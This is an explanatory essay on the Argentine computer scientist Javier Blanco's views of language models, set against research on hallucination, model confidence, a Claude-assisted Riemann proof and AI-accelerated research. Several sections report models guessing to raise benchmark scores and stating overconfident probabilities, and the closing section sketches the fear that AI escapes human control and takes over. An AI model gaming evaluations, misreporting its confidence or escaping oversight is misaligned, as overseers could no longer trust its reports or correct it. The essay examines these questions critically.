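# Javier Blanco on artificial intelligence, language models and ChatGPT

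## Who Javier Blanco is and where he has spoken about AI

Javier Blanco is a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina, who works on the philosophy of computation. He studies what a program is, what machines can and cannot compute, and how computers change the people who live with them. He has a doctorate in computer science from Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, and is a full professor at Córdoba's faculty of mathematics, astronomy, physics and computing (FAMAF). Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written and lectured on artificial intelligence and on language models, the systems behind such chatbots. Engineers train a language model on very large amounts of text, and it then generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece.

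His other posts are in both computing and the humanities. The author's note to Blanco (2024), in *Cognición computacional*, lists him as deputy director of Córdoba's doctorate in computer science and as director of a master's degree in technology, politics and cultures, which the faculties of social sciences, of philosophy and humanities, and of arts run jointly. Since 2000 he has also taught at the National University of Río Cuarto, in the south of Córdoba province.

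Blanco's philosophical work began long before the current excitement about AI. He had already spent 15 years on it when the Córdoba newspaper La Voz interviewed him about the recommendation systems of Netflix and Spotify. Much of it starts from Gilbert Simondon, a twentieth-century French philosopher who thought that we must study how machines work before judging them. In *Los modos de existencia de los objetos computacionales*, Blanco tries to apply Simondon's method to computers, which Simondon hardly discussed. Simondon's influence also shows in the La Voz interview, where Blanco calls algorithms "a crystallised human reality" and objects to people who talk as if technology came from outside culture.

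Blanco gave that interview about sixteen months before ChatGPT came out, though the page has no date and readers can mistake it for a comment on today's AI. The reporter mentions the "recent" Cannes festival, where the film director Agnieszka Holland complained that only algorithms curate the streaming platforms. The Hollywood Reporter's *Cannes* (2021) carried her remark in July 2021. The interview is therefore good evidence of how Blanco thought about machine learning before ChatGPT, but not of what he thinks about language models.

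For those, the traceable record consists of two university texts from 2024, one of which mentions two further occasions:

- July 2024: the article "Cognición computacional" ("Computational cognition"), in issue 17 of the philosophy journal *Resonancias*. Blanco had submitted it by 29 April.
- 2024, June at the earliest: the lecture "La peligrosa idea de Turing" ("Turing's dangerous idea"), at Río Cuarto, for a postgraduate diploma in data science. Blanco speaks in it of that year's Indian election as over, hence the month.
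- The week before the lecture: a call from a Uruguayan journalist who wanted an interview.
- The afternoon of the lecture: a second talk, on how political organisations understand digital technology.

Blanco gave the lecture printed in *La peligrosa idea de Turing* (Blanco and Ruiz, 2024). The mathematician Marcelo Ruiz is also credited because he introduced it. Ruiz had told Blanco to say whatever he liked, but pressed him to question the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "data science".

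### What he takes from Turing

The title plays on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. Turing's idea dates from 1936, when the English mathematician Alan Turing took up David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement of formal logic, whether it can be proved. Turing showed that no such procedure exists. To do so, he first had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is, and Blanco dates the notion of the computer from that definition. He likes *The Imitation Game*, the film about Turing's life, but complains that it skips the most important year, 1936.

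Turing began with a person calculating on paper. The person looks at one symbol at a time, follows a fixed list of rules and needs no insight. A Turing machine is the same thing stripped down: a tape of squares, a head that reads one square, and a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which rule comes next. (Wittgenstein later remarked that Turing's machines are humans who calculate. Blanco's comment is that "don Ludwig" hadn't discovered much, since Turing says so on the second page.)

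A simple machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Logicians call a method of this kind *effective*. Blanco calls it an algorithm in the strict sense, meaning a precise step-by-step method that solves a given problem. He adds what he calls Turing's thesis, that some Turing machine can carry out any precise method. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "precise method" is an everyday notion with no mathematical definition of its own. The evidence for it is that the other definitions logicians proposed, in very different terms, cover exactly the same methods.

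The rules of the adding machine are a short text, so one can write them on a tape. Turing described a single machine, called the universal machine, that reads such a text along with some input and does whatever the machine described in the text would have done. This idea made computers possible. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. On a modern computer, the program that does this job is an interpreter.

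Every program can serve as data for another program. Blanco concludes, in a publication with Ruiz, that programs and data do not differ in kind, because something is data only when a program takes it as data. A compiler, for example, translates a program from one language into another, and an operating system loads and runs programs that its makers never saw. Blanco calls programs that work on other programs "metaprograms" and considers them the normal case in computing. Machine learning is another instance, since a training program produces the trained one.

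He borrows another consequence from John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers. It is easier to say what a clock does, which is turn its hands, than to explain its mechanism. Von Neumann thought that beyond a certain complexity the mechanism must become easier to describe than the behaviour, and Blanco considers the computer the first machine past that point. The whole mechanism of a Turing machine can be described on a sheet of paper, but no list of what it can do would ever be complete.

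The same paper of 1936 also set a limit. Suppose somebody had a checker that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program will eventually stop. One could then write a contrary program around it. Given the text of some program, the contrary program asks the checker whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If the report is "stops", the contrary program runs for ever; if the report is "runs for ever", it stops. Now give the contrary program its own text. If it stops, the checker must have reported that it runs for ever, and if it runs for ever, the checker must have reported that it stops. Either way the report was wrong, so no such checker can exist. This is the halting problem. (Turing's own theorem concerned machines that go on printing digits for ever, and later logicians gave it the form that Blanco cites.)

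The result rules out a single method for deciding whether every program stops, but many individual cases can still be settled. The adding machine certainly stops, because it moves left at every step and the number has finitely many digits. Other cases are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and that search stops only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false.

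Blanco is interested in how this changes the idea of mechanism. He recalls the historian of science Georges Canguilhem's remark that philosophers have always based their idea of mechanism on the machines of their day, from the catapult for Aristotle to clockwork and water-driven automata for Descartes and later the steam engine. Turing's definition was the first that also identified the limits of mechanism. Blanco insists that these limits apply to humans too, so if no program can solve the halting problem, human minds cannot solve it systematically either.

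The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that the mind can do more than any program. Blanco thinks this argument fails. He seems right that the theorems alone don't prove the conclusion, since Lucas and Penrose would also need a person who can reliably tell which programs stop, and nobody has found one. But his version relies heavily on the word "systematically", which assumes that whatever people do reliably they do by some method. That is close to what they deny.

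### Programs that come with reasons

If no general checker exists, a programmer who wants to be sure of a program has to find an argument for that particular program. This was the main theme of Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who taught at Eindhoven for some two decades before moving to Texas in 1984. He held that testing can show that a program has errors but never that it has none. For example, no series of trials can cover the infinitely many numbers the adding machine might be given. A short argument covers them all, because the machine turns the 1s at the right-hand end into 0s and the next digit into a 1, which is how one carries when adding by hand.

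Four of the six sections in Blanco's article open with a quotation from Dijkstra. One is about scale. A microsecond and half an hour of computing differ by a factor of about a billion, and Dijkstra observed that no other profession has to bridge such a gap with a single technology. Programmers manage it by building in layers, so that someone working on one layer can rely on the layer below without thinking about its details. This works only if each layer does what its makers promise.

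Another quotation describes computing science as the interplay between symbol manipulation by machines (computing) and by humans (programming). Below it, Blanco writes that a programmer should supply both a working program and good arguments for why it solves the problem.

Machine learning gives up the second half. Without machine learning, a programmer could write the rule for a streaming service's suggestions by hand: if a viewer has finished two crime series this month, offer the most popular crime series the viewer hasn't seen. Anyone who wonders why a title came up can look at the rule, and the programmer can show that the program follows it.

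To train a program for the same job, engineers collect millions of viewing histories. They start with a formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are more or less random at first. A training program runs part of one person's history through the formula, compares the prediction with what that person watched next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights predict rather well, though no line of code mentions crime series. Blanco usually calls the result a statistical classifier, a program that estimates whether new data resemble the data it was trained on.

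He made the same point about Netflix to La Voz. A viewer's behaviour resembles that of ten thousand other profiles, so the programmer knows that there is a correlation but not why. He accepted then that programmers might discover the criteria later, though "it is not obvious". By 2024 he had hardened his position and called the opacity of these systems intrinsic, meaning that nobody, including their programmers, can tell from the weights why a given output appeared. He also describes a justification of the finished program as usually missing and impossible to construct. He cites Lars-Erik Janlert, who expects a program to cause a process, describe that process and come with reasons to trust it. Trained systems cause a process, but they describe it poorly and come without reasons to trust them. Janlert calls making them "dark programming" and doubts whether the results deserve to be called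 programs.

Blanco's use of the word "algorithm" also changed. In La Voz he treats machine learning as one group of algorithms among many, whereas in 2024 he says that its products are not strictly algorithms. This can mislead, because a trained recommender works by exact arithmetic, one step after another, so it is an effective procedure and everything that Turing proved applies to it. It lacks the other half of Blanco's definition, a stated problem that the steps can be shown to solve. His practical worry about the word is more convincing. People hear "the algorithm" used for trained classifiers, learn that some of these are biased or repeat the past, and conclude that all programs are like that. He calls this a fallacy of composition and thinks it makes the present kind of software look inevitable.

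The contrast between the two sorts of program is less sharp in practice than Blanco's article makes it. Most handwritten software has never had anything proved about it; companies test it, ship it and fix it when it breaks. Full proofs exist for some critical pieces, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, but they took years of skilled work. So the difference is mainly whether a programmer could supply a proof if somebody insisted.

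The task also matters, though Blanco says less about it. An argument in Dijkstra's manner needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Such a statement exists for adding one to a number, but not for finding "a series this viewer will enjoy". A hand-written rule has the same problem, because its author can prove that the program follows the rule about crime series but not that anyone will like the result. Engineers often turn to training because nobody can write the specification. Blanco's complaint is strongest when a specification exists, as in calculating a tax bill, and somebody uses a trained system anyway.

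## What language models do, and what Blanco says they cannot do

Blanco explains ChatGPT much as he explains Netflix. In both, he says, training produces a statistical classifier. ChatGPT's classifier sorts strings of words by whether they resemble correct language. ChatGPT also has a generator, which produces text that the classifier would accept. In the lecture he published with Ruiz, Blanco adds that training produces the classifier and generator together, and that the user's prompt selects a "semantic sub-network", which keeps the text on topic. The model then generates the text one word at a time, by weighted random choice.

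Blanco is right about the weighted chance, but a language model has no separate classifier. It is one very large formula that takes the text so far and gives a probability for every token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) that could come next. A small program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Blanco's description better fits the generative adversarial networks of the 2010s, in which one network learned to make pictures and another learned to tell them from real ones.

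The prompt is the beginning of the text, and it shifts the probabilities of everything after it. *Computation and its Connotations*, from the philosophy newsletter deontologistics, gives the example of "Beware of the", which makes "dog" or "step" likely. These probabilities reflect meaning as well as grammar, since dogs are the sort of thing one can beware of. Blanco's sub-network is a tolerable metaphor for this shift in probabilities, but the prompt does not literally switch on a region of meaning.

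Suppose the public library of Villa Rosa, an invented town, opened in 1931, but a newspaper once misprinted the year as 1913 and a few websites copied the error. Someone types "The Villa Rosa library opened in". The model computes a probability of 0.6 for 1931, 0.35 for 1913 and 0.05 for all other years together, and the program draws a year in those proportions, so about thirty-five of every hundred people who try this will read 1913. Once 1913 is in the text, a continuation such as "on the eve of the First World War" becomes likely, and the program can go on to produce a fluent but false paragraph.

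Engineers can also make the program always take the most probable piece. Everybody would then read 1931, or 1913 if the misprint had spread far enough to make that the more probable piece.

This is why Blanco thinks it makes no sense to say that a model lies or "hallucinates". A liar believes that the library opened in 1931 and says 1913 to mislead someone. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. In the example, the same calculation yields both years, and nothing has malfunctioned when the draw produces 1913. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) concede part of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They say that the error differs fundamentally from human hallucination, but keep the term as a label for plausible falsehoods. The label seems harmless. Blanco rejects it because he holds the more ambitious view that producing random text on some topic is *all* a model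 does.

### Four limits and a proviso

In his article of July 2024, Blanco derives four limits from this picture:

- Language models have no aspiration to truth.
- They have no intrinsic criterion for telling their true outputs from their false ones, and never will have.
- "No producirán nunca grandes novedades": they will never produce great novelties. He applies this to the programs they write as well as to their prose.
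- They are unlikely to improve themselves, because a program with an interesting new idea in it is an improbable text, and because the model's own code is incomprehensible.

He expects models to keep improving through more exhaustive training and the correction of common errors. The limits will remain, he writes, "unless there is some new conceptual leap", a condition slightly at odds with his "never". He also limits his point about self-improvement to current machine learning, and recalls that Turing already assumed in 1947 that some other kind of program might improve itself.

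### Truth, doubt and opacity

On truth, later research supports Blanco about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which engineers fit the model to a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this stage leads to falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof also partly supports Blanco's point about classifiers. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible wrong answers. If there are a hundred plausible wrong years for the Villa Rosa library, the cut-off is 0.01, and the classifier accepts 1931 but also 1913.

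Now test this classifier on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. The theorem states that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier rarely fails on it and the model rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. (The estimate goes back to Turing himself, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to gauge how much the sample had missed.)

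Companies then train the model further to answer questions well, this time rewarding correct answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which favours guessing. A model that guesses 1931 with a 0.6 probability of being right can expect 0.6 points, against none for abstaining. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so abstaining would be better. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly everything, though it got more than three quarters wrong. So "no aspiration to truth" describes pretraining well, but the effect of later training depends largely on what engineers choose to reward.

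Whether falsehoods are inevitable depends on how one counts an abstention. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on all inputs. By that definition, "I don't know" is presumably a mismatch too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts it as a valid response, and observes that a system would never state a falsehood if it used only a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Such a system could not do tasks like writing a poem.

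Blanco's claim that models lack any intrinsic criterion has held up less well. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. GPT-5's scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. The library example shows why this works. Two independent draws both give the right year, 1931, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but both give 1913 with a probability of only about 0.12. Requiring the answers to agree therefore removes more than two thirds of the wrong answers and two fifths of the right ones, without using any outside source.

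Models also use signals of this kind without such a procedure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models a thousand multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with the option to abstain. The models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the rival explanations the researchers tested.

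To test whether the confidence caused the abstaining, the researchers altered the activations of one of the models, Google's Gemma 3. Activations are the long lists of intermediate numbers a network computes while processing a question. The researchers averaged the activations from 25 confident answers and from 25 hesitant ones, then subtracted the hesitant average from the confident one. They used only correct answers, so that the difference would reflect confidence rather than success. Gemma abstained less when they added this difference to its activations on other questions, and more when they subtracted it.

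A model's stated confidence is a poorer guide. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that simple statistical readings of a forecasting model's activations gave well-calibrated probabilities (events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time), while the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. The paper describes overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This doesn't mean the model is lying, but the description "random text on a topic" doesn't explain this result either.

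These signals have weaknesses. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that models may not use their stated confidence sensibly when deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more when told of larger penalties for errors, but still answered far too often. With a penalty of three points or more, all four would have done better by never answering.

Better training on the same text also cannot correct an error that the text repeats throughout. If every website had copied the misprint, the model would give 1913 a probability of, say, 0.95, its two answers would agree, and its activations would show confidence. An internal signal can reveal that the training text is sparse or inconsistent, but not that it is consistently wrong. Blanco is right if he means that nothing inside a model guarantees truth, though a person who had read only those websites would be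 just as sure of 1913. But his sentence more naturally means that nothing inside a model helps to sort true from false, and that is mistaken.

The same experiments bear on Blanco's claim that trained networks are opaque. He writes that a trained network spreads what it has learned across its weights and has no recognisable logical properties, only empirical ones with doubtful credentials. Many engineers would agree. Diego Maniloff, an AI specialist from Córdoba, told La Voz in 2023 that it was almost embarrassing for people in the industry to admit that they could not open these models and see how they work.

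Kumaran's team found a pattern inside a language model that carries its confidence, altered it, and correctly predicted how the model's behaviour would change. This falls far short of explaining why the model gave a particular answer, or of proving that the model works. Still, it suggests that Blanco's word "intrinsic" is too strong. His remark before ChatGPT, that programmers might later discover a system's criteria, fits this finding better than his 2024 view does.

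### What the text reveals about a society

Blanco argues that even if nobody can rely on language models for knowledge of the world, they give privileged access to *ideology*, by which he means the beliefs, ideas and meanings that structure social life. We know that a generated text reflects what people have said or written on the subject, even though we don't know whether it is true. In the lecture he compares ideology to what the philosopher Timothy Morton calls a hyperobject, something too large for anyone to experience directly, and treats ChatGPT as an interface to it.

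The idea comes from *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (Jacobin, 2023), an essay by Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University. The essay opens with a condolence message from an office at Vanderbilt University after a shooting at another university. The message contained conventional language about coming together as a community and promoting inclusivity, but a footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. The example suits the thesis because institutional boilerplate repeats what such institutions always say.

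Weatherby has since developed the argument in a book, *Language Machines* (2025). It draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its relations to all the other words in the language. Nobody could ever inspect that whole system. Weatherby told Robin Manley in an interview that language models give us "quantitative access" to it for the first time, however partial and imperfect. In the Villa Rosa example, the 0.35 for 1913 is useless to a historian of the library but quite informative about how far a misprint has spread. One could study a phrase like "A good mother is" in the same way, by collecting a thousand completions and counting how often each appears.

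ChatGPT is poorly suited to this, because its makers deliberately changed its probabilities after pretraining to make it polite and helpful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before this later training and matched it less closely afterwards. A thousand completions from ChatGPT would therefore mix a society's commonplaces with a company's policy, and a reader could not easily separate them. Blanco mentions the corrections but doesn't draw this conclusion. A model that has only been pretrained would serve his purpose better.

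It is also unclear whose ideology one would be reading. Weatherby admits that the models favour the present and phrases that are common on the internet. In *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, Kirschenbaum (2025) notes that Weatherby uses examples only from English and German, and seems to mean Indo-European languages when writing about language as such. This matters for a philosopher writing in Córdoba, because a model trained mostly on English text might give good access to the commonplaces of North American institutions and much poorer access to those of Argentina.

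### Novelty and the Riemann hypothesis

Models could not prove an open conjecture if they only reflected what people have already written. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

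It is hard to think of a greater novelty in mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, so the achievement is not Claude's alone, but Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof contradicted Blanco's "nunca" ("never") a little over two years after he said it.

He is wrong to infer that "novelty is improbable" from the claim that "models generate probable text". An argument can reach a conclusion that nobody has reached before even if each line is fairly likely given the lines before it. Anyone who can try often and recognise success can also obtain an improbable text. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the missing step of a proof on each attempt, and that a checker throws out the failures. The chance of at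 least one success is about 63% after a thousand independent attempts and over 99% after five thousand.

However, the checker, Lean, supports Blanco's claim about intrinsic criteria on this point, because the criterion that settled the matter lay outside the model. Lean is an ordinary program that people wrote by hand. It solves a precisely stated problem, whether each line follows from the previous ones by the rules, so it is an algorithm in Blanco's strict sense. The Lean community certified the proof after several independent checks, and would have been foolish to do so merely because Claude had generated it.

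It survives in a reduced form, though. Human mathematicians also feel certain of proofs that turn out to be wrong, which is why journals have referees. The episode also complicates Blanco's complaint that machine learning gives us results without reasons. Nobody can prove that Claude works properly, but its output came with a complete justification, in more detail than anyone would want to read. A trained system can apparently produce the kind of argument Dijkstra asked for.

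This only helps where an automatic checker exists. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. No such checker exists for the opening date of a library, so somebody has to go to the archive.

### Self-improvement

Blanco's doubts about self-improvement rest partly on the claim about novelty, and that part fails because the claim does. His other reason is that a trained model has no comprehensible code to improve. This overlooks his own point in the lecture that training relies on "traditional" programs, which engineers write and can read. A model that helps to write a better training program can contribute to a better successor without anyone or anything deciphering the model's weights.

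Something like this is under way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gained access to internal data at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research.

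Outsiders can't fully examine the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate concerns clearly specified tasks, where success is easiest to measure and to train for. It also describes a company in which people use AI to build better AI, whereas Blanco had in mind a program that improves itself. If he meant a model that rewrites itself with no human involved, METR's finding doesn't refute him. But he was wrong to argue that models could contribute little new to making programs, including their own successors.

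### Was there a conceptual leap?

Blanco could still appeal to his proviso. When he wrote, the best-known models were trained mostly to imitate text, then adjusted somewhat to human preferences. In September 2024, two months after his article appeared, OpenAI released o1, the first of what companies now call reasoning models. To train such a model, engineers give it problems with checkable answers, let it generate long chains of intermediate steps, and adjust its weights to make the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. The model therefore learns which steps tend to lead to correct answers, as well as what people tend to write.

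The difference shows even in simple tasks such as counting letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports ten trials in which DeepSeek-V3, a model without such reasoning, was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, one. A defender of Blanco could say that he had allowed for exactly this leap, and that his four limits correctly described the models of early 2024.

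His article gives this defence some support. He explicitly limits the point about self-improvement to the machine learning of his day and never defines "conceptual leap", so the article does not strictly rule this reading out. Rewarding correct answers instead of likely ones also directly addresses his complaint that models do not aspire to truth.

Most of the article suggests otherwise. Blanco expects more training and correction to improve models *within* the limits, and a reasoning model is still a network of weights that generates text piece by piece, after more training. The new conceptual foundations he hopes for at the end of the article would produce systems that overcome the opacity of statistical classifiers and have access to their own code. Reasoning models print their intermediate steps, but their weights are as hard to read as before. By that standard the leap hasn't happened,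 and models have passed his limit on novelty without it.

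## Intelligence, understanding and the fear of extinction

In both of his 2024 texts, Blanco disputes Kate Crawford's claim that "AI is neither artificial nor intelligent", probably the most quoted sentence about AI in the humanities. It comes from *Atlas of AI* (2021), her book about the mines, warehouses and data behind the technology.

Crawford objects to the word "artificial" because of what AI is made of. In a passage that The Geneva Observer's *Atlas of AI* quotes, she calls it "both embodied and material", a product of fuel, human labour and infrastructure, among other things. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that a project begun in 2016 had changed her mind. She and Vladan Joler spent two years tracing everything that makes an Amazon Echo work, from the mines and smelters to the dumps where such devices end up. She also objects to "intelligent" because she thinks the field began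 with an "original sin", the assumption that computers resemble brains and will develop if we train them like children. She says AI is really statistical analysis on a large scale, with all the problems of its data.

Blanco accepts nearly all of this as fact, though he adds that badly paid people label the data for many systems but not all, since engineers can also train on synthetic data. He disputes Crawford's conclusion. People have always made artificial things out of raw materials and hard work, so needing both doesn't make AI any less artificial. In the lecture he points to the Chinese term for AI, *rén gōng zhì néng*, whose first two characters mean "person" and "work". Blanco is right about the word "artificial", but Crawford is mainly criticizing the picture of AI as weightless software in a "cloud", which "immaterial" would have described better.

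His objection to the other half is about the people who repeat it. He writes that they do so with a certain relief, as if it were a revelation. He suspects that they take human intelligence as the model and count anything else as intelligent only so far as it resembles us. There is some historical support for this suspicion. Prodigious mental arithmetic was once considered a mark of genius, and people began to call it mindless after machines had learned to do it.

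According to Blanco and Ruiz, Javier Blanco's target in the lecture is Crawford herself, whose position he calls humanist, "too humanist". That seems unfair, because she also dislikes using humans as the yardstick for intelligence. Her book opens with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof but was really reading the faces and posture of the people who questioned him. AI researchers tell the story as a warning against seeing intelligence where there is none. Crawford draws the opposite lesson, that Hans was communicating across species and performing in public, and nobody recognised that as intelligence.

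### Another name for it

Blanco would rather replace "artificial intelligence" with "computational cognition", a term he takes from William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that "intelligence" makes people think of IQ tests and the very bright, whereas AI researchers have always worked on seeing, remembering and using language as well. Elephants do some of these things, and they are surely intelligent in ways that we are not. "Artificial" suggests a fake, but a program that composes in the style of Bach does write music, whether or not the music is good.

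The new name lets one ask what a program does without first ranking it against people. It is hardly more modest, though. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, counts belief, consciousness and emotion as cognition, and gives the field the working assumption that all of it is computable. Blanco repeats most of that list without objecting. Someone who wanted a sober term for a statistical classifier has ended up with a grander one. (Others in Argentina have tried too. Fernando Peirone, whom Gulman (2024), in *Hoy la Inteligencia Artificial es un significante vacío*, interviewed, prefers "non-human cognitive powers".)

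Blanco also argues against the contrast by looking at human intelligence. The epigraph of his article, "all noetic intelligence is artificial", comes from Stiegler (2023), the text of a lecture that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler gave in Shanghai in 2018. "Noetic" means the kind of intelligence that can become conscious thought. Stiegler argues that people think with things they have made, such as writing, telescopes and calculating machines, which store memories outside the body and pass them on. Blanco considers language one of the most important of these. An animal's intelligence can only fail, which in the end means that the animal dies, but people can also build tools that make them stupid. Stiegler calls this artificial stupidity, and Blanco thinks we are in the middle of it.

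The argument shifts between two senses of "artificial". A woman who works out a sum on paper relies on an artefact, but nobody manufactured her. Stiegler shows that human thought depends on made things, which is a good reason not to treat thought as purely natural. It doesn't follow that a person and a program are artificial in the same sense, or that comparing them is pointless.

For that last claim Blanco relies on Dijkstra, and quotes the same joke in both texts. In a speech to computer scientists in Texas, Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers don't say that submarines swim, though they do say that aeroplanes fly. This is a fact about English, and a naval engineer who wants to know how deep the vessel can go, and how fast, learns nothing from it.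 Blanco treats "think" and "understand" in the same way. One should find out what a program can do and leave the verb to the dictionary. (The joke is at the expense of Turing, whom Blanco calls one of his heroes of the twentieth century.)

### Gödel, and what machines may yet do

Blanco identifies four limits on language models, but his rejection of Lucas and Penrose's argument shows that he isn't a sceptic about machines. Their argument is usually explained through the theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

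Gödel showed that for any consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". Consistent means that the system never proves a contradiction. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that a human can see that G is true, while a machine built on the system can't prove it. He thought that no machine is equivalent to a human mind, since one can construct such a sentence for any machine of this kind.

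The trouble is that the human being has seen only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement itself. To assert G outright, one has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians are fairly confident of this for the usual axioms of arithmetic, but nobody could tell by inspection whether a program as complicated as a mathematician's mind is free of contradictions, and mathematicians' minds may contain contradictions too.

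Rapaport notes that no argument that some part of cognition is beyond computation has won the kind of acceptance that the halting problem has. He concludes only that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail. Blanco goes much further, saying in the lecture that the steady development of algorithms seems to indicate that they will end up exceeding *any* human mental process. Refuting Lucas doesn't establish that, because an algorithm may exist and still take longer than anyone can wait. Stiegler quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly on this point, who says that all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time". Blanco's forecast rests on the record of progress, which has improved since the lecture.

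Blanco expects this and also writes that language models will never produce great novelties, but the two claims don't contradict each other. He would say that the limits apply to programs produced by present machine learning, while the forecast covers everything one could ever program. He insists on this distinction throughout the article, where he calls the variety of the algorithmic world literally infinite and adds that the products of machine learning don't necessarily share that variety.

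The distinction is weaker in practice. A trained model is also a program, so the question is whether training can find the programs that exceed us, and Blanco has no proof that it can't. Rapaport warns that showing something isn't computable requires a logical argument, and that the failure of every method tried so far is not one. The same caution applies to what training can achieve. Much of the progress that impressed Blanco also came from machine learning. Near the end of the lecture he recommends humility because language models, "a rather simple technology", now show abilities that people recently thought exclusively human.

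### Judgement

Blanco concedes one difference between people and present machines, writing that machines perhaps lack judgement. He takes the term from Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, who divides intelligence in two in *Reckoning and Judgment*. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgement is dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. A program can calculate a patient's chances with and without an operation, but a doctor with judgement also knows that the numbers are about a person and cares whether they are right.

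The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's, explains the condition in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. A system that registers an object as an object must be able to get that object right or wrong, and the difference must matter to the system itself. Smith wrote before ChatGPT, but Mitchell thinks his verdict still holds, because language models receive a world that people have already put into words.

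Blanco's acceptance of this is a little odd, given his complaint about human yardsticks. Judgement in Smith's sense is an ideal that people set for themselves and often fall short of. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay, calls the conception "highly idealized" and finds it unclear as a guide to where machines should be used. Blanco avoids some of the difficulty by treating the lack of judgement as a present difference that might disappear. He is more interested in how statistical classifiers affect the judgement of people who live among them, and in making this point he puts the word "human" between question marks. Smith similarly feared that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect only reckoning from each other.

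### Why Blanco declines the question of extinction

Smith's idea also gives a reason not to fear the machines. Mitchell quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less."

Blanco devotes two paragraphs to extinction. He describes the fear that AI will surpass human intelligence, escape human control and take over the world, and that this will happen sooner if AI can improve itself. He declines to discuss this fear further because it seems to him to rest on mistaken conceptual assumptions. He writes that forms of computational cognition have their own characteristics, which need not match ours, and that present systems have no human desires or emotions and there is no reason why they should.

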